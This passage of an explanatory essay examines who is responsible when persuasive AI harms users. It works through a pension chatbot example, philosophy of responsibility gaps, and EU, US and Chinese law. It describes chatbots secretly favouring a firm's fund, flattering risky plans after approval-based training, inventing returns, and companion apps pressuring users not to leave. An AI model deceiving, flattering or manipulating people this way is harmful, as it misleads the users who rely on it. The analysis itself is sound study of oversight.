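The firm also has to choose what to compare. Withholding the chatbot from one group lets it measure the chatbot's overall effect, including the effect of any useful explanation of fees. To isolate the effect of the instruction to favour the firm's fund, it can give both groups the chatbot but include the instruction in only one version. It can learn more by recording each saver's needs before the conversation. More purchases of the fund by savers it suits might mean that the chatbot explains it well, but an increase among savers who need easy access to their money would be a reason to remove the instruction.

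Comparisons like this are part of what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour across many cases and then redesign or retrain it. The paper distinguishes this from real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm. The pension firm needs real-time checks to catch an invented return or an obvious threat, and systemic ones to catch influence too slight to see in any one conversation. The paper also warns that oversight can create an illusion of control if it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. An analyst who finds that the chatbot is steering savers into an unsuitable fund needs the authority to change the prompt or switch the chatbot off.

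Such a trial on customers raises the consent problem that the Zurich researchers ignored, because one group of savers would be using a chatbot that the firm suspects of misleading them. The firm could first test the chatbot on volunteers who invest imaginary money, as in the DeepMind study. If the result looked safe, it could then run the trial with customers who had agreed to help compare versions of the chatbot, and stop early if they began choosing funds that did not suit them.

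## How should responsibility be divided between designers, operators and users?

Suppose the pension firm's chatbot passes its tests and still leads thousands of savers into a fund that costs them money. The savers may want someone to blame, explain what happened, stop it happening again and pay them back, but one person may not fill all four roles. For example, a sales manager at the firm may be to blame for a reply that only an engineer at the AI company can explain. The firm may also owe the savers money even if nobody there did anything wrong.

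### Blame, explanation, prevention and payment

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the "responsibility gap" is at least four connected problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because they intended the harm or could have foreseen and prevented it | Everyone who worked on the pension chatbot has a reasonable excuse |
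| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | An adviser cannot tell a saver why the chatbot recommended a fund |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | A state pension agency uses the chatbot, and the supplier keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Managers look only at sales |

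Active responsibility can fail when people do not see that they have a duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their harm to privacy or well-being is not her job. It can also fail when people know their duty but lack the training to carry it out or the strength to resist pressure. The pension firm might have both problems, with a product manager who thinks any extra saving is good for people and a junior analyst who dislikes the hidden instruction but has a sales target to meet.

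Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat compensation as one of the purposes of blame, not as a fifth gap. They also discuss schemes that pay victims without anyone having to prove fault. Such a scheme would help the savers, but on its own it might do little to change the chatbot, because a rich company can treat the payments as a cost of doing business. It would also leave out any harm that nobody can prove, which is a serious weakness when the harm comes from persuasion.

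Blame and compensation divide differently. If two managers together approve a lie to savers, each may be fully to blame, but the savers should recover their losses only once.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias started this debate in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they knew about and could control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that sets out what the machine will do. An operator who then uses the machine accepts responsibility for the results, while the manufacturer remains responsible for defects. For example, someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

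No manual can fully describe the behaviour of a machine that goes on learning after its sale. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since they left the factory. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes it would be unjust to blame anyone.

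The argument fits a recommender feed better than a chatbot that has stopped learning. But nobody at the AI company or the pension firm can say in advance what the chatbot will tell a particular saver, so part of the argument applies to it too.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning of their dangers. Much of what savers would blame the firm for is a similar kind of decision, since it chose to give them an unpredictable adviser and what to tell them about it.

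### Replies to Matthias

Defenders of human responsibility argue that people who delegate nudging to an automated system remain responsible for it. If a restaurant's digital menu switches at five o'clock to a version designed to make evening customers spend more, the owner is as responsible for that version as for a printed menu. If the restaurant instead uses an app in which a learning system picks a menu for each customer to maximise long-term profit, nobody can say why a given customer sees a given menu. Yet people still wrote the software, decided to use it in this restaurant, set profit as its goal, chose which parts of the menu it could change, and shaped the data it learned from. Nudges were also indirect before they were automated, since a manager who puts up a poster in a cafeteria need not be there when people read it.

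People are responsible for these decisions, but making them does not mean that anyone foresaw a particular result. The system might learn that one customer orders more when she is upset, and start showing her desserts on bad evenings. The owner asked for profit and never thought of this. Whether he is to blame depends on whether he should have expected it.

People should foresee more risks as evidence accumulates. The first company to train a chatbot on users' approval might reasonably have been surprised when the chatbot learned to flatter them. After OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, a company that does the same without testing for flattery can hardly claim the risk was unforeseeable. It can be blamed because the general risk is now familiar, even though each conversation is as unpredictable as before.

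Another reply is that some harm will be nobody's fault and that this is not a moral problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care. They argue that we can treat AI the same way if its makers reduce the risks as far as is technically feasible and distribute them fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that this standard could leave engineers to judge their own work. Reasonable care is even harder to define for persuasion, because an AI that changes someone's mind has not necessarily failed.

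Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, also denies that there is a gap in culpability, but thinks the gaps in accountability and active responsibility are real. He argues that Matthias demands full and direct control, when partial control is enough for blame. People who set up a system, supervise it and can stop it have partial control. On his view, harm is blameless only if nobody intended it, nobody was careless and nobody could have prevented it, as when an attentive driver hits someone who suddenly runs into the road.

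He is more worried that reliable automation may lead the people who work with it to feel that the machine is in charge and that its results are not their own doing. The automation researcher Cummings calls this effect a "moral buffer". An adviser at the pension firm who tells a customer that "the system recommended it" may be sincere, but she has failed to explain the advice and is unlikely to try to improve it.

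Khomkhunsorn is persuasive about this danger, but his case against the culpability gap is weaker. He shows that somebody would be to blame in an organisation designed for human control, but he admits that such a design is complicated to put into practice. Forty people at two companies could each make a small, reasonable-looking decision and together produce a chatbot that misleads savers. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it existed in bureaucracies long before machine learning.

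Some of the disagreement is about concepts. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that the dispute repeats an older one about the importance of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. The dispute matters in practice when, for example, a saver is angry but nobody deserves her anger. Her case is a responsibility gap if responsibility is mainly about who deserves resentment, but if it is mainly about who owes her an explanation, the firm can do a good deal to close the gap.

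### Does the saver's own decision break the chain?

The lifts left the executive stranded whatever he decided, but the saver moves her money herself, and the firm could argue that this ends its responsibility. People often accept this argument when someone makes a free and informed choice. For example, a shop that sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer is not responsible if he later attacks someone with it. But a persuader tries to bring about the person's choice, while the shop did not try to bring about the attack.

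Early literature on persuasive technology addressed this problem in 1999, with examples such as home finance software whose makers had secretly agreed to promote certain companies' shares. It argued that persuaders are responsible for what they persuade others to do, without reducing anyone else's responsibility. If one man talks another into a murder, the killer is fully responsible because he made the choice, and the persuader is responsible as well. When a slot machine entices someone to gamble away their savings, its makers, the business that bought it and the gambler all share responsibility, but the machine is not to blame. It also held makers responsible for side effects they could reasonably have predicted. Someone who persuades a stranger to eat a kumquat is not to blame for a very rare allergic reaction, but would be if the allergy were common.

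The murder example is a poor guide to cases where a chatbot persuades someone to choose a bad pension fund. The killer knows what he is doing and that it is wrong, whereas the saver mostly harms herself and may not know it. How much of the responsibility is hers depends on how the chatbot persuaded her.

When a firm's chatbot persuades a user by rational means, she keeps most of the responsibility for her decision. If the chatbot accurately explains that share prices can fall, and she buys shares that then fall, nobody has wronged her. The firm is still responsible for the accuracy of the explanation and for leaving out anything important, such as a cheaper fund.

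When a chatbot exploits a weakness, the saver may know all the facts but be less able to weigh them. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports that pessimistic language from a chatbot can put people in a negative emotional state that makes them more likely to comply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) identifies six tactics that companion chatbots use when someone tries to say goodbye, including hints that the user will miss something by leaving. People stayed longer than they had intended because they felt pressured, not because they were enjoying themselves. The more aggressive tactics were more likely to provoke a backlash, while subtler ones could work unnoticed.

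These users could have closed the app, so they keep some responsibility for how they spent the evening. But the company cannot cite their staying as evidence of a free choice, because the tactic was meant to make them stay. Users who are less able to resist should also bear less responsibility. A recently widowed saver is less able to resist than most people, and a firm has less excuse for frightening her when its chatbot has just read about her husband's death.

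If a chatbot deceives a user by inventing a past return of 9% a year for an investment, she may reason well from that figure and still make a bad decision. She remains responsible for the parts of the decision that the false figure did not affect, such as investing money she knew she would need next month. She may also have been careless not to look the figure up, but that does not excuse the deception.

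Language models also produce made-up figures when nobody wants them to, which is not strictly deception. The saver is in the same position either way, so her share of the responsibility does not change. But the charge against the firm or the AI company becomes carelessness instead of dishonesty.

Warning a user does not necessarily make her decision her own. Teng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's views on social issues even after the researchers had told them about the bias. A firm that relies on a warning should therefore have evidence that the warning protects people, not just that they saw it.

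### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. The failure then damages that person's reputation instead of the technology's.

Elish's main examples come from industrial and transport accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor and made a partial meltdown worse. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to judge its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with a pipe that had been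 causing problems for weeks. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to treating those mistakes as the full explanation.

The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona followed a similar course. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the backup driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, and that the built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also ask Uber to answer for testing unfinished software on public roads, and Arizona's authorities for encouraging the tests to attract technology companies.

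Blame does not always fall on the person nearest the accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. The story also broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form just after a sudden, public accident that someone on the spot seemed able to prevent.

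Losses from bad pension advice would emerge slowly, as the overdoses did, which might give investigators time to look beyond the nearest person. However, the saver clicked "confirm", so she looks like someone who could have prevented the loss, and she may think so herself. Elish warns that people who blame themselves may not use their legal rights, and a saver ashamed of her decision may never complain. Inside the firm, the person most likely to be blamed is an employee who approves hundreds of replies a day and cannot change the prompt.

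Elish's evidence is press coverage of a few well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often this happens, and none of the accidents involved a machine changing someone's mind. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* provides the closest experimental evidence on persuasion. It found that people who had read a campaign's secret instructions to its chatbot were more willing to see the campaign penalised. The researchers leave open when such reactions spread to the campaign's cause, and did not ask people to divide blame among an AI company, an operator and themselves. A saver who never learns of the firm's instruction may see nobody to blame except herself and the chatbot.

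### If the firm orders hidden favouritism

A fair division of responsibility must start from what each party knew, what it could change and what it should have checked. In the simplest version of the pension case, the firm tells the chatbot to favour the firm's own fund and not to disclose that it is doing so.

| | Knew | Could change | Should have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | The instruction, and what its fund charges | The instruction | Whether the fund suited the savers who bought it |
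| AI company | That its model follows such instructions | The model's training and the terms on which it licenses the model | Whether the model misleads people when an operator wants it to |
| Saver | That the firm sells funds | Her own choice | What a rival fund charges |

The firm and the manager who approved the instruction deserve most of the blame. The firm also owes savers an explanation and their money back. It could argue that anyone should expect a pension firm to promote its own products. That argument has some merit if the chatbot presents itself as a salesperson, but very little if it presents itself as an adviser.

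The firm also could not fairly say that savers should have noticed the bias. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% of the readers who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Another group received an explicit warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning and labels. A small label would therefore do little to move responsibility from the firm to the saver. It would have been prudent for her to compare charges, but her failure to do so does not reduce the firm's blame.

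The AI company's main duty is to prevent this kind of use, by training its model to refuse or by forbidding hidden favouritism in its licence. If it learned what this firm was doing and kept supplying the model, it would share the blame.

Compensation is harder, because nobody can tell which savers the chatbot influenced. Suppose, as before, that it persuaded 30,000 of the 330,000 savers who chose the fund, and that each of the 30,000 lost £500 as a result.

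- Total loss caused by the chatbot: 30,000 × £500 = £15 million
- Equal payment to everyone who chose the fund: £15 million ÷ 330,000 = about £45

If the firm had to pay only savers whose choice the chatbot had probably changed, it would pay nobody, because the chance that it changed any one saver's choice is 1 in 11. If the firm shared the £15 million equally, it would pay for all the harm it did, but the savers it misled would get back less than a tenth of their losses, and 300,000 others would be paid for a loss the chatbot did not cause. Equal payment seems better, because at least the firm would not profit from savers' inability to prove what happened.

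### If training makes the model flatter people

Now suppose the firm's prompt is honest and asks only for help with planning. A saver says she wants to put her whole pension into one technology company. The chatbot calls the plan bold and well reasoned, because the AI company trained its model on users' approval.

| | Knew | Could change | Should have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | That training on approval can produce flattery | The training, or which version of the model it supplies | Whether the model praises bad plans |
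| Firm | Perhaps only that customers like the chatbot | The prompt, the supplier, or when to adopt an update | How the chatbot responds to a few obviously risky plans |
| Saver | That the plan was hers and that she hoped for a yes | Whether to ask for objections or a second opinion | The risk of holding a single share |

The AI company is mainly to blame for the flattery. Matthias might disagree, since no engineer chose this reply or could have predicted it. Those who hold people responsible for the objectives they set would point to the decision to reward approval, and Khomkhunsorn would ask whether anyone was careless. They would disagree most about the first company to make the mistake. Now that the risk is well known, even Matthias's footnote would support blaming a company that sold the model without a warning.

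A warning would pass some responsibility to the firm, much as an operating manual does, but only if the firm could act on it. A general notice that the model "can make mistakes" gives the firm almost nothing to act on, whereas a report that the model endorses one in five risky plans would give the firm a reason to add a safeguard or wait for a better version.

The saver has no contract with the AI company and may not know its name, so the firm should explain what happened and compensate her. It can then try to recover the money from the AI company. She bears more responsibility than in the case of hidden favouritism, because the plan was her own and she could have asked what was wrong with it. It would be reasonable for her to bear part of the loss, though a smaller part if the chatbot had told her she did not need a second opinion.

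### If the saver asks to be pushed

In this version, the saver has arranged, as described earlier, for the chatbot to argue with her if she tries to sell in a panic. Markets fall, and the chatbot talks her out of selling, using the agreed methods. Prices then fall further.

| | Knew | Could change | Should have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | The goal, the methods and her own habits | The arrangement, which she could end at any time | Whether it still suited her circumstances |
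| Firm | That it earns fees while she stays invested | The limits on what the chatbot may say | Whether the chatbot ever agrees that a customer should sell |
| AI company | That its model can be persuasive | How reliably the model keeps to the limits a user sets | Whether it still does so late in a long argument |

If everyone kept to the arrangement, nobody is to blame for the saver's loss. She should bear it herself because she chose to let the system persuade her.

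Her consent covers only the goal and the methods she agreed to. If the chatbot invents a forecast of a quick recovery, it has given her false information, and the firm is responsible. The firm is also responsible if she says she needs the money for her mother's care and the chatbot treats this as more panic. People who give consent great weight would say she accepted that risk too. Others would say that a firm which offers to hold customers to their plans takes on a duty to notice when those plans no longer make sense. The second view is more convincing here, because the firm earns more when it fails to notice.

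A golden rule proposed in 1999 for such cases is that designers should never try to persuade anyone of something the designers themselves would not agree to be persuaded of. The rule is a useful check on the firm's managers, but it is incomplete because a wealthy manager might happily accept an arrangement that would ruin a customer with no other savings.

### If an outsider misuses the model

Finally, suppose a fraudster opens an account with the AI company, instructs its model to pose as the pension firm's adviser, and persuades a saver to transfer her pension to him.

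| | Knew | Could change | Should have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Everything | Everything | Nothing that would excuse him |
| AI company | That criminals impersonate financial firms | Whether the model plays along, and who keeps an account | Signs of fraud in how customers use the model |
| Firm | Perhaps nothing, until customers complained | What it tells customers about how it contacts them | Reports of impersonation |
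| Saver | That an "adviser" had contacted her | Whether to transfer the money | The firm's real telephone number |

The fraudster is fully to blame. His decision to commit a crime weakens the link between the AI company and the loss, but the link remains because this kind of fraud is easy to foresee. If the company ignored repeated reports about the account, it is to blame for that failure. It did what anyone could reasonably ask if it tested the model against impersonation, watched for abuse and closed the account promptly.

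If anyone could download the model, its designer would have no account to close and could not recall the copies, so nearly all of the designer's duty to prevent fraud would fall before the release. The pension firm bears the least responsibility, since it did not choose the model or write the prompt, but it is well placed to warn its customers once it hears of the fraud.

The saver was deceived about who she was dealing with, and a telephone call might have saved her pension. Being unlucky or incautious is no reason to leave her with the whole loss, but the person who ought to repay her may be impossible to find. Matthias points out that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost through taxes and insurance. A fund paid for by AI companies and financial firms could do the same for fraud victims without treating every contributor as a wrongdoer. Charging companies more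 if their models are used in more frauds would also give them a reason to prevent fraud.

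## What does the law require, and of whom?

No law in the EU, the United States or China requires meaningful human control over every persuasive AI system. Lawmakers have banned some manipulation, required human oversight of some systems, and left much of the rest to disclosure rules and lawsuits. Nearly all the duties fall on designers and operators, while users mainly have rights.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the most. Under the Act, a firm that puts a system into service under its own name can count as the system's "provider" even if it licensed the model from another company. If the pension firm sells to savers in the EU under its own brand, it may be both provider and deployer of the chatbot, while the AI company is the provider of the underlying model.

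### Designers and operators: the ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans certain manipulative AI and binds both providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The table applies them to the version of the pension chatbot that secretly favours the firm's own fund.

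| Condition | Pension chatbot |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met if it invents returns or plays on fear, less clearly if it only lists the fund first |
| The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide differently as a result | Arguably met for the 30,000 savers it won over, though nobody can name them |
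| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful for a loss of £500, likely for a saver who loses most of her pension |

A company could break the law without anyone intending the harm, or even the manipulation, because the guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data. They also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist. Manipulation therefore does not have to be hidden under EU law, whereas Susser and colleagues say it must be.

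Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The list clearly covers an elderly saver, but it may not cover a recently widowed saver of 50.

The harm threshold leaves a lot of manipulation lawful under the Act. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harmful outcomes from harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone tries to get around a person's reasoning, and point out that the Act mainly covers outcomes. They add that small harms to individuals may amount to a large harm to society. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue that 30,000 losses of £500 are significant together, but the wording leaves this unclear. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines: up to €35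 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The bans have applied since February 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the bans became enforceable a year earlier. It also found that, about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority. People can also go to court for an order to stop the practice, but the Act gives them no express right to damages, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

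Ordinary consumer law covers some of what the ban misses. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading customers in ways likely to change what they buy, and it has no "significant harm" test. If the pension chatbot invented a past return of 9%, the directive would probably be easier to use against the firm than the ban.

### Designers: oversight of high-risk systems

A ban tells a company what its system must not do, but it doesn't require anybody to watch the system. That duty comes from Article 14, which applies only to systems the Act classifies as "high-risk". The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

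- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These requirements resemble the conditions for meaningful control that philosophers and campaigners proposed. But Article 14 is about people assigned to oversee a system, such as a bank employee who reviews a credit score and can reverse it before it affects the applicant. A reviewer who overrides a chatbot's argument an hour after a voter has read it does not undo its effect on the voter.

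The Act sets its strictest oversight rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act has no equivalent rule for persuasive systems.

Article 14 also does not yet bind anyone in the areas relevant here. The rules for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers had expected.

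The same regulation weakened a duty that applies more widely. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. The tracing condition requires someone who understands the system, and this duty was one of the few in EU law that encouraged such understanding for low-risk systems too.

### Which persuasive systems are high-risk

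A system's classification depends mainly on its intended purpose, as defined by its provider. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it would apply the list. Adding a human reviewer does not make a high-risk system low-risk, because the system's intended purpose stays the same.

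| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that a party uses to win votes | Yes |
| System that targets political adverts at voters | Yes |
| AI that recommends a party after asking about a voter's views | Yes |
| Neutral chatbot that tells voters when and where to vote | No |
| General feed that also recommends political posts | No |
| Tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review | No |
| System that assesses a person's risk to price life insurance | Yes |
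| Chatbot that recommends pension funds | Probably not |
| Companion that recognises emotions from a face or voice | Yes |
| Companion that only exchanges text | Usually not |

An AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it to influence votes or turnout, whether or not it succeeds. A campaign chatbot would be high-risk even if it persuaded nobody. The X feed that made some users more conservative in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues probably would not be, because it recommends posts of every kind. Classifying systems by intended purpose makes sense as product regulation, since a company can know the purpose before selling the product, but it means that oversight depends little on how much influence a system has.

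The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* welcomes the draft's examples but finds it unclear how general-purpose chatbots are treated. A chatbot that declines to give voting advice is outside the category, but one without that safeguard might count as a voting advice tool. The organisation also wants the Commission to include feeds tuned to promote or suppress election content. It expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

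The pension chatbot probably falls just outside the high-risk list. The draft extends the category for life and health insurance to personal pension products, because they can greatly affect someone's livelihood in old age, but the category covers only systems that assess a person's risk or set prices. The draft's examples of systems outside the separate credit-scoring category include those that assess whether a product suits a customer or make personalised marketing offers. The firm's software would therefore need human oversight from December 2027 if it used the saver's health to set the price of her pension, but probably not if it talked her into an unsuitable one.

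AI companions fall into a similar gap. In the first annual review of the Act's lists, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) acknowledges that most self-help chatbots fit none of the high-risk uses, though the most harmful may break the Article 5 bans and some count as medical devices. The Commission promises to monitor the others. It can add new high-risk uses by itself, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they pose at least as much risk as uses already listed. Pension advice might fit under essential services, but friendship and romance have no obvious place in any of the eight areas. The Commission does not have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

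A persuasive system can therefore escape both the ban in Article 5, if it manipulates people too mildly, and the oversight duty in Article 14, if its purpose is not one the article covers. A firm that runs such a system must still obey consumer and data protection law, and its users must be told that they are talking to an AI. But the AI Act does not require anyone at the firm to be able to understand, correct or stop the system.

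### Designers of the largest models

The AI company has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The most capable of these models count as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must assess and reduce that risk. They can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always examine, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

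The code covers manipulation in which a model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Signatories must evaluate the model, decide beforehand what level of risk they will accept, and withhold the model if it exceeds that level. This comes closer than Article 5 to requiring control in advance, because the provider has to act before anyone has been harmed.

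However, the duties apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, and that model is far below the usual threshold. The code also may not address a model that steers savers towards one firm's fund, because the prompt that causes this is the firm's.

Supervision is also divided. The EU's AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus extended this to companies in the same group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The AI Office would therefore supervise an AI company's own chatbot, while a national authority would normally supervise the pension firm's chatbot, which runs on a licensed model.

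### Operators: a person on request

The strongest right to human involvement in the pension case comes from consumer finance law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers contracts for financial services made at a distance, such as online, and its rules have applied since 19 June 2026. EU consumer law counts personal pensions as financial services. The European Parliament explains that if a trader uses chatbots or automated advice, customers can request human intervention to understand how the contract would affect their finances. Member states must also limit "dark patterns", deceptive designs that push customers towards a choice.

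The directive gives savers the right to have a person explain the contract. This helps a saver who is confused or suspicious, but does little for one the chatbot has already convinced, because she has no reason to ask for a person. If she does ask, the person she reaches will also work for the firm, and may have the same sales target as whoever wrote the chatbot's prompt. The directive doesn't require anyone to look for conversations in which a saver should have asked for a person but didn't.

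Social networks and other online platforms have different duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. They may not design their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users, and they must explain the main factors that decide what their feeds recommend. The largest platforms must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, the rule behind the Dutch case against Meta. They must also assess and reduce the risks their algorithms create for society. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke the Act. A chat window on the pension firm's own website is not an online platform under the Act, because it does not publish users' content to the public.

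In the United States, state legislatures were the first to regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Its duties fall on operators, meaning whoever makes such a chatbot available in the state. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They may not run a chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must, at least every three hours, suggest a break and repeat that it isn't human. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on their crisis referrals.

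SB 243 requires a referral, which software can make automatically, but it does not require a person to join the conversation. It also excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it would probably not cover the pension firm. New York has a similar law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025 and which the state's attorney general enforces.

China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like interactive AI. If a user clearly stated that they intended to kill or harm themselves, the provider would have had to put a human in charge of the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, and it prohibited providers from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. Providers must now follow the final measures, which took effect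 in July 2026, rather than the draft. The draft's takeover rule is therefore better evidence of what the regulator thought workable than of what providers must do now.

This kind of handover resembles a commander's power to call off a strike. It suits a crisis because the user's own words trigger it. It would not help a user whose AI companion has gradually persuaded her to distrust her friends, because she may never type anything alarming.

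### What courts have done

American courts have dealt with persuasive systems mainly after someone has been hurt. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with the app's characters. She relied on product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, and argued that the companies had released a dangerously designed product without adequate warnings. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused his death.

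The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on similar grounds in August 2025. Their son had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The same approach suits chatbots because it treats persuasion as a property of the product and avoids arguments about any single message.

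The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it might help the family of an AI companion's user but not a saver with a bad pension. The saver would have to rely on contract, consumer or financial law.

### Control in advance or liability afterwards

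The table sorts the main rules by when they take effect on the company, as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who bears the duty | Before harm or after it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and deployers | A ban in advance, but with no set method of control | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Before: human oversight by design | From December 2027 |
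| General-purpose AI code | Signatories with the most capable models | Before: testing and limits on risk | Voluntary |
| Distance finance directive | Financial firms | Before a contract: a person on request | In force |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Before: design rules, and risk checks for the largest | In force |
| SB 243 | Companion operators | Both: a crisis protocol, and a right to sue | In force |
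| Product liability and negligence | Mostly designers | After | In force, with new EU rules from 9 December |

Only Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires something close to meaningful human control over a system in use, and it will apply to few persuasive systems. The other rules mostly regulate the product itself, what must be disclosed, or what happens when a user is in crisis. That may be the better approach for feeds, because nobody could review each ranking decision.

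The AI Act's newest ban suggests how lawmakers could close part of the gap. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can break this rule unintentionally if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces such images and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A similar rule for persuasion could require safeguards against invented financial returns, for example, even without proof that anyone had suffered significant harm.

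### Free speech, proof and cost

The free speech objection is that much speech is meant to persuade, so a government that may punish a chatbot for being too convincing could use that power against opinions it dislikes. American companies have a real legal argument, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a platform's choices about what to include in its feed can be protected expression. The Court left open whether this holds for algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Early in Garcia's case, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and the case settled before the question was decided.

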